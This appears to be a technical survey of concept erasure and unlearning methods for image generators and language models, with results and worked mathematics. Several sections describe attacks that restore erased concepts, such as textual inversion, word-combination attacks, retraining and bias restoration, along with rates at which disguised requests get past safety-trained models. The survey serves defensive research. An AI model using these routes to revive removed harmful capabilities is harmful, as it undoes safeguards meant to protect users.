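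SuMa maps the collected vectors onto a second subspace, made up of vectors saved early in each search, when they still represent something more general. These early vectors are closer to the target than the ordinary word for the general concept is, so the weights need to change less. When Nguyen and colleagues erased celebrities, the attack succeeded 9% of the time against SuMa and 2% against STEREO, a method that pushes the model away from all the collected vectors. But on a standard image distance, where lower is better, SuMa scored 17.9 and STEREO 26.3, compared with 17.0 for the unedited model. SuMa is slow because it repeats the search many times, and it works less well on broad concepts such as nudity.

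### Adding directions when traces survive

The right number of directions is hard to guess in advance. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) introduces PARSE, a method that grows the subspace only when a search finds something left to erase.

PARSE first computes how a prompt with each word in the generator's vocabulary changes the noise prediction, and ranks the words by how closely this change resembles the target's. It then keeps only the words whose generated images show the target. When the target is "apple", for example, this filter drops "fruit". The remaining words give the first directions to delete from the cross-attention values. Before deleting these directions, PARSE subtracts any part of them that lies in a protected subspace built from the rest of the vocabulary.

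Next, PARSE runs textual inversion on the edited model to find a vector that makes the target reappear. It scales this vector to length one and removes the parts that lie in the erased and protected subspaces. If the remainder is longer than 0.6, PARSE adds its direction to the erased subspace and searches again, for up to five rounds. The table shows how often the target appeared with and without this expansion. "Inversion attack" is a new textual inversion against the finished model, and "word attack" combines existing words.

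| Target | Direct prompt, without → with | Inversion attack, without → with | Word attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 2.1% → 2.1% | 24.0% → 3.4% | 27.0% → 5.4% |
| Van Gogh's style | 3.0% → 0% | 10.0% → 6.0% | 4.5% → 0% |
| Garbage truck | 4.0% → 0% | 13.0% → 8.6% | 6.0% → 0% |

The largest gains were for nudity, the broadest of the three targets, and a test with direct prompts would not have detected them. The inversion attack resembles the search that PARSE uses, so some improvement against it was likely. The success rate of the word attack, which works differently, also fell.

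The protected subspace can prevent the method from fully erasing some sub-types. For example, if the method protects "soldier", any part of the shift for gunfights that also belongs to "soldier" stays. The protected subspace also has to be smaller than the full span of the vocabulary. Saha and colleagues retain about 40,000 words on average, and their vectors would normally fill the whole space and leave nothing to delete. The first step takes about five hours on eight large processors but only has to be run once for all targets. Each erasure then takes about 11 minutes.

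### Grouping sub-types under a parent

Related sub-types can share an edit. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* uses a language model to sort a long list of concepts into groups, such as macaws and bald eagles under "bird". Each group $j$ gets one small weight update, $A_jB_j$, instead of one for each concept. Training adjusts $A_j$ so that the words for the unwanted concepts stop attending to the parts of the picture where those concepts would appear.

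The method fixes $B_j$ in advance so that it ignores the directions found in descriptions of the parent. If $h$ is the vector for "bird", then $B_jh$ is close to zero, and

$$(M+A_jB_j)\,h\approx Mh .$$

The edited layer therefore treats "bird" almost as it did before, while "macaw", which has a part of its own, can change.

Grouping reduced the size of the updates from 28.5 to 7.1 megabytes, but classifiers recognised the erased concepts about as often with groups (5.8%) as without (6.0%). The method has a different goal from erasing a heterogeneous concept, because it removes listed child concepts and protects their parent. Applied to violence, it would remove what is specific to gunfights and riots but preserve the violent content they share. It also works less well when the concepts in a group have little in common.

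### Separate edits in language models

For language models, SPUNGE (short for "split, unlearn, merge") splits the unlearning data by sub-type, trains a separate copy of the model to unlearn each part, and merges the copies. Merging raises the same problem as averaging steering vectors. Let $\tau_s$ be the change in weights that unlearns sub-type $s$. A plain average of $K$ copies multiplies each $\tau_s$ by $1/K$. If the changes overlap, the shared part stays at full strength, but the part specific to one sub-type shrinks. Adding the changes instead keeps every specific part, but also adds up the copies' side effects.

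Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method, PISCES, uses a single model and a set of sparse autoencoder features. It looks for features whose directions most strongly raise or lower the probability of words related to the target concept, and a person then checks the list. PISCES edits only the weight vectors in which one of these features is strong. It sets the feature to a negative value, which suppresses it more effectively than setting it to zero. If "violence" has split into features for gunfights, riots and bloodshed, the engineer can select all three.

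They tested the method on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and uranium, with 50 questions about each. In the table, 100% is the accuracy of the unedited model. RMU, the comparison method, fine-tunes the model to disrupt its representations of the unwanted topic. "Retraining" means fine-tuning the edited model on text about the concept that does not contain the answers.

| Measurement | Gemma 2 2B: PISCES | Gemma 2 2B: RMU | Llama 3.1 8B: PISCES | Llama 3.1 8B: RMU |
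|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased concept | 14.3% | 21.8% | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| Similar topics | 84.1% | 77.2% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| Erased concept after retraining | 51.5% | 79.4% | 65.4% | 93.2% |

PISCES had the clearest advantage after retraining, which suggests that it removes more of the stored knowledge rather than only suppressing the answers. But more than half of the original accuracy still came back. Across the eleven concepts in Gemma, accuracy on the erased concept was lower when the selected features matched the concept well (a correlation of −0.72). General knowledge was lower when more features were selected (−0.64), probably because every edited vector adds a small reconstruction error. Covering more sub-types may therefore do more damage to general knowledge, and the method can't erase a sub-type that the autoencoder has not learned as a feature. The scores pool all the questions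 about a concept, so they do not show whether any part of it survived better than the rest.

### Removing what nonlinear probes can find

All the edits so far aim at particular directions, and a nonlinear probe may still detect the concept in what remains. LEOPARD, the method from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, is still a linear projection, but it chooses the subspace so that the whole distributions of the classes match. It measures the mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $x$ and $\tilde x$ be independent examples from one class, and $y$ and $\tilde y$ from the other. Then

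$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,\tilde x)+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,\tilde y)-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),\qquad k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The function $k$ measures how close two points are. If examples are closer on average to their own class than to the other, the total is positive. With this choice of $k$, the total is zero only if the two distributions are identical. LEOPARD adjusts the projection by gradient descent to make the total small. In practice, matching distributions does not reliably remove strong linear signals, so a two-stage version applies LEACE first.

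On BERT's representations of biographies, the two-stage version reduced a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, where guessing gives 53.5%. It kept only 150 of 768 dimensions, and the accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions reduced both accuracies to 54.1%. LEACE deletes a single dimension for the same label, so protecting against nonlinear probes can require deleting far more dimensions.

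With a coarse label, LEOPARD can also fail to remove a rare sub-type. Suppose the violent pictures already match the peaceful distribution except for one sub-type, which makes up a share $w$ of them. The squared discrepancy between violent and peaceful pictures is then $w^2$ times the squared discrepancy between that sub-type and the peaceful pictures. For a sub-type with a share of 1%, this factor is one ten-thousandth, so removing the sub-type barely lowers the loss. For a label with several classes, LEOPARD adds up the discrepancies between all pairs of classes. If the classes are sub-types, each pair counts equally, however rare the sub-type is. In a test with three classes of word (male-biased, female-biased and neutral), this version reduced a neural network's accuracy from 100% to 36.3%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

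MANCE goes further and moves each example in its own direction. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, start from the idea that natural representations occupy only a small, curved part of the space, and that an edit which stays within it should do less damage. One round of the method has four steps:

1. A small neural network learns to predict the concept, and its gradient shows which change to an example would most affect the prediction.
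2. The method finds the example's nearest neighbours among the unedited representations and computes the main directions in which they vary.
3. It keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along these directions, and gives more weight to those with more variation.
4. It reduces the example's component along the result, but moves the example by no more than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

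The method repeats these steps many times and retrains the network every eight rounds, because removing the easiest signal can expose another. This design seems well suited to concepts with several sub-types, since a gunfight picture and a riot picture have different neighbours and gradients. The standard version needs only a yes-or-no label. For several classes, the engineer can train a separate network to distinguish each class from the rest.

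Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE in 119 settings, covering 13 language models and 40 attributes of faces. Adding it to INLP, LEACE or another earlier method consistently reduced what probes could recover. Their strongest version first applies LEACE and then deletes two more directions in which the spread of the classes differs most. It outperformed Obliviator when both methods had the same limit on damage to other concepts. MANCE also keeps the original number of dimensions, so the edited vector can go back into the network, whereas Obliviator's output may have a different size. But the researchers scored each attribute as a whole, so their results do not show whether MANCE removes rare sub-types along with common ones.

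### What perfect erasure can and cannot remove

Suppose that an edit succeeds completely, so that the edited representation $x'$ is statistically independent of the concept $z$. Information theory then limits what can survive. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about a label $y$, measured in bits, and the mutual information $I(x';y)$ is how much of that uncertainty the representation removes. If $x'$ contains no information about $z$, then

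$$I(x';y)\le I(x';z)+I(x';y\mid z)=I(x';y\mid z)\le H(y\mid z).$$

The information that the representation retains about $y$ thus can't exceed the uncertainty about $y$ that remains once $z$ is known. In the chest X-ray data, the uncertainty about pneumothorax is 0.65 bits, and knowing whether the patient has a tube reduces it to 0.50 bits. Perfectly erasing the tube label would therefore reduce the most that an embedding could reveal about pneumothorax by at least 23%. If every patient with a tube had pneumothorax and nobody else did, no information about the diagnosis could remain. A better algorithm can't avoid this loss, because it follows from the association between the labels.

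Nested sub-types behave differently, since they can survive perfect erasure of the coarse label, as in the earlier example of gunfights. A picture's sub-type $s$ determines whether it is violent, so the information about sub-types splits into two parts:

$$I(x';s)=I(x';z)+I(x';s\mid z).$$

Perfect erasure of "violence" makes the first part zero but does not restrict the second. If half of all pictures are violent and the three sub-types are equally common, the second part can be as large as $\tfrac12\log_2 3$, or 0.79 bits, which is enough to identify the sub-type of every violent picture.

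The information that survives an edit may be about something other than violence, such as the setting. Suppose a representation records whether a picture is violent and whether it is set in a room, a street or a square. Violent and peaceful pictures are each spread equally over the three settings, but bloodshed always happens in rooms, gunfights in streets and riots in squares. An edit that deletes only the record of whether a picture is violent makes the representation independent of violence, but it leaves the setting, which still distinguishes the three types of violent picture.

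A probe can then use the setting to distinguish gunfights from peaceful pictures in general. If it gives every street picture a high score, all the gunfights but only a third of the peaceful pictures score high, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. However, gunfights are undetectable when compared only with peaceful streets. Whether keeping information about the setting counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the erasure. It is not a failure for an image generator, which should still be able to draw streets. But a hospital that erases "has had surgery" may also need to prevent a recipient who knows that a patient had surgery from learning which operation it was.

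The labels determine which of these outcomes an eraser is meant to produce. If the labels only separate violent pictures from peaceful ones, LEOPARD would only have to make the two groups match as a whole. Sub-type labels would also require it to make streets indistinguishable from rooms and squares, so peaceful pictures would lose their settings too. An engineer who wants to hide the sub-types but keep the settings can instead compare each sub-type with peaceful pictures with the same setting.

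### What the engineer must know in advance

Most of these methods protect against the sub-types that somebody thought to include, and they differ in how the engineer has to specify them.

| Method | What the engineer supplies | When a sub-type can escape |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE with sub-type labels | Many labelled examples of each sub-type | Its shift lies partly outside the deleted directions |
| CASteer | Pairs of prompts for each sub-type | Its vector is missing, or the average dilutes it |
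| Orthogonal Concept Erasure | A list of targets and replacements | Its name is not on the list |
| SuMa and PARSE | The target and example pictures | The search does not find it |
| Concept hierarchy | A list of concepts to group | Only its parent is on the list |
| SPUNGE | Unlearning data split by sub-type | The data omit it, or merging weakens its edit |
| PISCES | An autoencoder and a choice of features | No selected feature represents it |
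| LEOPARD and MANCE | Labelled examples, with or without sub-types | The examples omit it or include very few |

Extra directions may do little for a sub-type that is missing from the list. Suppose that there are $K$ listed sub-types and one unlisted one, that all the shifts have length one, and that every pair has cosine $c$. Deleting all $K$ listed directions leaves the unlisted shift with a squared length of

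$$1-\frac{Kc^2}{1+(K-1)c}.$$

With three listed sub-types and a cosine of 0.5 between every pair of shifts, deleting all three listed directions leaves an unlisted shift with 79% of its length. Deleting only the average of the three leaves the same amount, because the unlisted shift overlaps with the others only through what they all share, which the average direction already contains. Deleting the two extra directions reduces what remains of each listed shift from 58% to zero but doesn't shorten the unlisted one any further. Even with an endless list of sub-types, the unlisted shift would keep 71% of its length. Real sub-types are less symmetrical, so the extra directions would remove more of an unlisted shift that closely resembles a listed one.

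The celebrity experiment shows the same limit in practice. After Sun and colleagues erased a hundred celebrities, the detector still recognised 94.4% of the pictures of a hundred others. They wanted to preserve everyone who was not on the list, but this result would be a failure for someone who wanted to stop the generator from drawing any celebrities.

Methods that search for surviving traces of a concept do not need a list of its sub-types, but their results depend on the examples they start from. Textual inversion, for instance, searches for a prompt that reproduces a given set of pictures. If all the pictures show bloodshed, the search will tend to find more prompts for bloodshed, no matter how many rounds it runs.

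## Training a model so that one direction is enough

All the edits so far are applied to whatever representation training produced, and the engineer usually has to list or label the sub-types to cover them. The alternative is to train the model so that a simple edit later covers the whole concept. How well simple edits work already varies between models. *CGCE* (2025) reports that projecting unwanted content out of a prompt's vectors erases it cleanly in image generators that use CLIP as their text encoder, but only partly in those that use T5, even when every token is edited.

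### Reserving a direction for red

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) train a network to represent a concept along a direction chosen in advance. They tested the method on small autoencoders for colours. An encoder turns a colour's red, green and blue values into a vector of four or five numbers, scaled to length one, and a decoder reconstructs the colour from it. A vector of four numbers with a fixed length can vary in only three independent ways, as a colour can, so the network has little spare capacity.

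The target concept is red, and its reserved direction is the first coordinate, $v=(1,0,0,0)$ in the smaller network. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus extra terms for each representation $z$:

- **Anchor:** $1-z\cdot v$, for examples labelled "red" only. It pulls them towards $v$.
- **Separation:** the average of $(z_i\cdot z_j)^{100}$ over pairs of examples. The high power makes this term negligible unless two representations almost coincide, so it stops colours from crowding together.
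- **Repulsion:** $z_1^2$ and $\max(0,-z_1)$, for all examples. These push everything out of the first coordinate, and especially away from its negative half. Only the five-number network uses them.

The labels were rare and unreliable. Each time a pure red example came up in training, it had an 8% chance of being labeled. The chance was 0.8% for an orange halfway between red and yellow, and 0.03% for yellow. On average, 83 of the 96,064 training examples were labeled, or about 0.09%. The formula for these chances implies that only about one label in six went to pure red. Most of the others went to similar shades, so the labels already covered some variety within the concept.

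### Suppressing red and deleting it

Fraser and Wielopolski removed red in two ways. Suppression projects out $v$ at run time, but only if the component along $v$ is positive. Weight deletion permanently sets to zero the weights that write or read the first coordinate. The encoder then rescales what is left to length one. For pure red almost nothing is left, so the rescaled vector can point in nearly any direction.

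This gives a rough prediction for each method. If the decoder draws a suppressed red as middle grey, the mean squared error is $\tfrac14$. If it draws a deleted red as a random colour, the expected error is $\tfrac13$. The table shows how much the error rose for each colour.

| Colour | Four numbers: suppression | Four numbers: deletion | Five numbers: suppression | Five numbers: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
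| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.213 | 0.343 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| Magenta | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Green | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Blue | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cyan | 0.000 | 0.341 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Grey | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the four-number network, deleting red also destroyed cyan, its opposite, because the network had placed cyan in the negative half of the same coordinate and deletion removes both halves. Suppression leaves the negative half unchanged.

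The repulsion terms solved this problem, but only in a larger network. *Experiment 2.9*, a report from the same project, describes an earlier attempt that kept all colours away from the direction opposite red, but deletion then removed far more than red. The experimenters suspected that the network was too small to meet all the constraints, so they added a fifth number and more layers. Repulsion also had to be strong early in training to clear the coordinate, so that the anchor could then pull red into it. Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed weighting of the terms that worked.

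The table describes the most selective networks on a shortlist drawn from 60 training runs per experiment, so typical results were worse. Fraser and Wielopolski compared runs by measuring how well a colour's similarity to red predicted how much that colour was damaged, using $R^2$, where 1 is perfect prediction. Suppression was reliable, with an average of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Deletion averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and some runs scored below 0.1. Fraser later reported on the project's Manifund funding page, *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, that choosing in advance what a deleted red should turn into solved this problem.

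Fraser and Wielopolski warn that a little further training might reverse even a successful deletion. Colours that relied on the deleted coordinate produce unusually short vectors before the rescaling, which could show an attacker what to restore.

### Concepts that need a plane

Hue is circular, so one direction cannot represent it. For such concepts, a term that penalises everything outside a reserved subspace replaces the anchor. Fraser and Wielopolski reserved the first two of four coordinates for vivid colours by adding $z_3^2+z_4^2$ to the loss for labelled examples. The network arranged the hues into a colour wheel within that plane, even though the label was only "vivid" and did not specify the hue.

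Deleting both coordinates raised the error by 0.253 to 0.333 for the six main hues, and by at most 0.001 for black, grey and white. The model then reproduced vivid colours as shades of grey. One coarse label was therefore sufficient to gather a concept with many sub-types into the reserved space, once that space was large enough. But the labels covered every sub-type, since each fully vivid hue had the same 1% chance of receiving one.

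### Sub-types that nobody labelled

A sub-type with no labels is the harder case. Yellow is close to being one, and suppressing red affected it slightly. An autoencoder tends to give similar colours similar representations, so pulling red towards the anchor also pulls similar colours part of the way. In the selected network, the damage grew with the square of a colour's similarity to red, as expected from a projection.

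Projecting out the anchor direction removes little of a sub-type whose shift points well away from the anchor. Anchoring therefore helps with unlabelled sub-types only if training also pulls their shifts towards the anchor.

The repulsion terms could even have the opposite effect, because they apply to every example. If an engineer labels only bloodshed and gunfights, the terms push riots out of the reserved direction along with peaceful scenes. Most red examples in the colour experiment also had no label, but they were the same colours as the labelled ones, so moving the labelled examples moved them too. Riots have much less in common with gunfights, so moving gunfights may not move riots.

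Another of Fraser's experiments suggests that this is a real risk. Fraser trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on colour-mixing equations such as "red + blue = purple". Some equations used colour names and others used the numerical codes common in web design, but none used both. The model learned to mix colours in both notations but represented the two notations differently. A variant trained on equations that used both notations could combine them but still represented them separately. Neither model had an anchor, but if a model with separate representations did, pulling the word "red" towards the anchor might well not move the code for red.

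Larger models may have the same problem. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) shows that language models can fail to connect different presentations of one concept, such as the same facts in English and Swahili. In the worst case, they learn a parallel representation for each. To test anchoring directly, one could label red only in equations with colour names, delete the reserved direction, and check whether this also affects equations with codes.

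### From colours to language

Fraser has since anchored red in a small transformer. The labels marked whole equations that contained red, without specifying which word was red. Probes found red along the reserved direction, and the model mixed colours about as accurately as before. Without repulsion, the anchor also pulled all the other colours towards it.

When Fraser reported this, the deletion test had not yet been run. The test is harder to pass in a transformer than in the autoencoder, where all information about a colour passes through one short vector. A transformer keeps a separate representation for each word at each layer, and later layers can combine them, so a model that has lost "red" from one representation might recover it from another.

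The colour experiments therefore show that the method can work when similarity is easy to define and the right labels are known. Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge that neither is true of language, where similarity depends on context and labels depend on judgement. Jesse Hoogland, head of the research organisation Timaeus, recommended funding the project but worried that it would move to small language models too late and then to large ones too soon. Hoogland was also wary of going straight to a concept as abstract as deception.

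### The argument for Concept Concentration

Concept Concentration (COCA) applies a similar idea to existing language models. Yang, Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (2025), and published the paper at ICML 2026 as *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*.

They argue that an edit can erase harmful concepts without degrading useful behaviour in a linear setting, but that such erasure is infeasible in the general nonlinear setting. They base the linear claim on the *LEACE* theorem, although it guarantees only the smallest change, and the X-ray results above show that even the smallest change can do harm. For the nonlinear setting, they give a theorem that if an edit must make the representation fully independent of the concept, the least disruptive choice is to map every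 input to the same vector, which also destroys all the useful information.

The theorem as stated in the 2025 version is false, and the four-point example used earlier to explain LEACE is a counterexample. In that example, LEACE moved the points to $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, each equally likely with and without the concept. The result is independent of the concept, and the mean squared change is 1, compared with 3 if every point were mapped to the overall mean. The proof wrongly assumes that a representation independent of the concept must be constant once the concept is known. Independence requires only that the representation have the same distribution in each class.

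The weaker claim that nonlinear erasure often has significant drawbacks still holds, as LEOPARD's results on biographies showed. That is enough reason to try to simplify the boundary between harmful and harmless requests before editing.

### Retraining with explicit reasoning

Yang and colleagues changed the training data to simplify the boundary. They took 10,000 illegal requests and 60,000 ordinary ones and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the responses. Each new response begins with reasoning about the request and names the concepts it involves. It then states whether any of them is unsafe and ends with a refusal or an answer.

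They trained two kinds of edit on this data. LoFiT adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads, and ReFT replaces the part of a representation that lies in a small subspace with a learned value. The table shows, for the original and rewritten responses, how often the models gave unsafe answers to plain illegal requests and, on average, to six kinds of disguised request that differed from the training examples.

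| Model and edit | Disguised requests: original → rewritten | Plain requests: original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoFiT | 44.9% → 10.4% | 2.5% → 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ReFT | 44.3% → 22.4% | 6.0% → 0.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoFiT | 40.0% → 16.9% | 6.0% → 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ReFT | 39.5% → 20.6% | 6.5% → 2.7% |

The models remained useful. With LoFiT, Llama's average score on mathematics and coding tests went from 43.6% to 44.3%, and Qwen's refusals of safe requests fell from 32.8% to 21.2%. But the training worked better against some disguises than others. For Llama with LoFiT, one kind of disguise stopped working altogether, while the success rate of another, which uses computer code, fell from 77% to 36%.

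These large gains don't establish that harmfulness now lies along one direction, because part of the improvement probably comes from reasoning before answering. Combining LoFiT with a different training method that also teaches reasoning reduced the rate of unsafe answers to disguised requests to 17.1% in Llama and 18.6% in Qwen. The main evidence about the representation itself is a two-dimensional plot of Llama's middle layer. After the retraining, harmful and helpful requests separate more clearly in the plot, and disguised requests lie closer to plain ones.

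Yang and colleagues also show that, in a simplified model, the covariance between the representation and the harm label lies along a single direction. As with LEACE, this is true of any yes-or-no label, so it doesn't establish whether the sub-types share that direction.

A more direct test would apply a simple edit before and after the retraining. Yang and colleagues tested one such edit, affine concept editing, which removes a harmful direction and adds a harmless one. In Llama, it reduced the rate of unsafe answers to disguised requests to 9.3%, but the average score on mathematics and coding fell to 7.3%. They used it only without the rewritten data, so it is unclear whether the retraining would have prevented that drop in scores.

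COCA also erases harmful concepts in an unusual sense, because the retrained model has to recognise a harmful concept, and even name it, to refuse. A probe would probably detect harmfulness more easily than before retraining. The method suits a chatbot that should decline certain requests, but it would not help a hospital that wants to make a label undetectable in its embeddings.

When Yang and colleagues replaced the specific concepts in the training responses with a generic one, such as "violation of ethical guidelines", every kind of disguised request succeeded more often, by between 3.5 and 36 percentage points. Training seems to work better when the responses name the particular harm, so COCA still relies on detailed labels, although a language model supplies them. The disguised requests test new ways of asking, but Yang and colleagues did not leave a whole category of harm, such as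 fraud, out of the training data to see whether the retrained model would still refuse it.

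## What happens to neighbouring concepts

Every erased concept has neighbours that the edit should preserve but that lie close to it in the representation. For violence, these include target shooting, which involves guns, surgery, which involves blood, and carnivals, which fill streets with crowds as riots do. An edit that removes every kind of violence may damage all three.

### The cost of covering more sub-types

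The formula for a sub-type's residue also applies to neighbouring concepts. If a neighbour's shift has a cosine of $c$ with the deleted direction, orthogonal projection leaves $1-c^2$ of the shift's squared length. The shift loses 9% of its squared length at a cosine of 0.3 and 81% at 0.9.

Deleting more directions can do more damage to neighbouring concepts. Suppose that three sub-types of violence, bloodshed, gunfights and riots, have perpendicular shifts of length one, and that target shooting has a cosine of 0.6 with gunfights and zero with the other two. The average direction of the three sub-types then has a cosine of $0.6/\sqrt3$, or 0.35, with target shooting. Deleting that direction removes 12% of target shooting's squared length, while deleting all three directions removes 36%. However, deleting only the average direction leaves each sub-type of violence with 82% of its length,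 and deleting all three removes the sub-types completely.

For a neighbour with cosines $a_1,\dots,a_K$ to $K$ perpendicular sub-types, the losses from deleting the average direction and from deleting all $K$ directions are

$$\frac{(a_1+\dots+a_K)^2}{K}\qquad\text{and}\qquad a_1^2+\dots+a_K^2 .$$

Erasing a direction for each sub-type never removes less of a neighbouring concept than erasing only their average direction. The two losses are equal when the neighbour has the same cosine to every sub-type. For example, a neighbour with a cosine of 0.2 to each of the three sub-types loses 12% either way. The extra directions therefore remove the most extra from neighbours that resemble one sub-type in particular, such as surgery, which resembles bloodshed.

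As with residues, the effect on the model's output depends on how later layers respond to the weakened signal.

### Why close neighbours are hard to spare

A different linear map could delete the target and leave the neighbour whole. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, worked out what this costs. Let $v$ and $u$ be unit vectors for the target and the neighbour, with cosine $\rho$. If a map $P$ satisfies $Pv=0$ and $Pu=u$, then

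$$\|P\|\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},$$

where $\|P\|$ is the largest factor by which $P$ lengthens any vector. To see why, split the neighbour into $u=\rho v+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,s$, with $s$ a unit vector perpendicular to $v$. The map deletes the first part, so it has to rebuild all of $u$ from the second, which is shorter. The factor is 1.25 at a cosine of 0.6, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. Noise and other concepts that lie along $s$ grow by the same factor. If $u$ and $v$ are parallel or opposite, no linear map can meet both conditions.

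Allowing small errors helps little when the target and neighbouring concepts have nearly the same direction. If the cosine between them is 0.99, a map that at most doubles the length of any vector leaves a total error of at least 0.71, where total error is the change to the neighbour plus what remains of the target.

Samanta and colleagues studied the extreme case in small autoencoders. Each input had 16 numbers, or features, each present 10% of the time. The network compressed the input into four numbers and reconstructed all 16, so features had to share directions. The researchers gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions. The network could still distinguish them because its output units used ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. When only A was present, it raised A's output and pushed B's below zero, so ReLU set B's output to zero.

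Training can, on its own, give two features A and B nearly opposite directions. This happened in 13 of 240 runs when A and B occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together, although this change also made both features rarer.

The table compares several ways to remove B in 30 of these networks. The AUROC measures how well B's output detects B, and the error is the mean squared error in reconstructing A.

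| Intervention | AUROC for B | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Projecting out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Dividing B's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Training B's output towards zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Both edits to the representation more than doubled the error on A. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which covers the erased label and the average size of the change but not any particular neighbouring concept. Training B's output towards zero did not affect A's output because the experimenters had frozen the encoder and each output has its own weights.

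### A silent output can hide the concept

The training that spared A did not remove B. In all 100 networks of a larger experiment with the same geometry, B still raised the signal to its own output unit. But training had usually changed the unit's bias, a constant added before the ReLU, so that the total stayed below zero. When Samanta and colleagues restored only the bias to its earlier value, the AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold with a 1.1% false positive rate, the output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

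They also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value. This made the outputs larger, but mostly for inputs without B, and the AUROC was only 0.159. Anyone who tested recovery only on inputs with B would have mistaken the larger outputs for success.

Full recovery was impossible because the compressed vector contains only the difference between A and B. An input with only A, at 0.3, produces the same vector as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3. Restoring the bias still gave an AUROC of 0.811 when A and B had perpendicular directions, so B's recovery did not depend on the two sharing a direction.

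The result depended heavily on the network:

- With a second trainable layer, restoring the bias raised the AUROC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression.
- With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, suppression made the output smaller but left its AUROC at 0.851, so B was never hidden.
- When the encoder could also change, restoring the bias had no effect, and a linear probe's AUROC on the compressed vector fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

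The method also needs a saved copy of the old bias. All these experiments used artificial data. They show that a concept can still be recoverable when the output is silent, but they don't measure how often this happens in large models.

With the trainable encoder, preserving the other features unexpectedly suppressed B. When Samanta and colleagues trained only the 15 other outputs, the length of B's vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. The length didn't change when they left B out of the training inputs. B was independent of the other features, so its signal only interfered with their reconstruction, and training reduced that interference. A classifier built from decision trees could still detect B with an AUROC of 0.718, down from 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little noise reduced its performance to chance.

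Training on the concepts that should survive may also help remove the target. But real neighbouring concepts often occur together with the target, so the target's signal may help predict them. Training would then favour keeping part of that signal.

### How far damage spreads in image generators

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured how erasing one concept from an image generator damages others. They built NetFive, a set of 25 objects in five groups (dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment), and erased the objects one at a time by redirecting their prompts to an empty prompt. They then generated 500 pictures of every object and checked whether an image classifier's top five guesses included the right object.

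Erasing a concept mostly damaged closely related ones. After the researchers erased the English springer, a breed of spaniel, the classifier no longer found it in any picture, and scores for the other four dog breeds dropped sharply. Scores for most objects outside the group hardly changed. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells), which the unedited model already drew poorly. Their scores fell whatever the researchers erased, including "Van Gogh" and "nudity".

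Erasing one object could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Projection geometry alone can't explain this asymmetry, since the loss $c^2$ is the same in both directions. One possible reason is that the same loss ruins a concept the model can barely draw but leaves a robust one recognisable. A neighbour the model draws poorly therefore needs its own test, even if it seems distant from the target.

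Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, introduced EraseBench, which covers more than 100 concepts and tests paraphrases as well as neighbours. After erasing "cat", for example, they test "kitten" and "tabby", which should also disappear, and "tiger" and "cheetah", which should not. The table shows how often CLIP recognised each kind of concept in Stable Diffusion images, for objects and for artists' styles.

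| Method | Objects: erased | Objects: paraphrases | Objects: neighbours | Artists: erased | Artists: paraphrases | Artists: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 61.9% | 40.3% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 52.2% | 61.0% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 45.3% | 22.8% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 36.7% | 49.2% |
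| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 37.4% | 27.4% |

UCE did the least damage to neighbouring objects, but it also left most paraphrases intact. Receler, which trains small added modules against adversarial prompts, removed far more paraphrases but lost about 20 percentage points on neighbours. This looks like the trade-off in the calculation above, especially since a tabby is a kind of cat, but the trade-off varies between methods. ESD damaged neighbouring objects about as much as Receler did, yet left two and a half times as many paraphrases intact.

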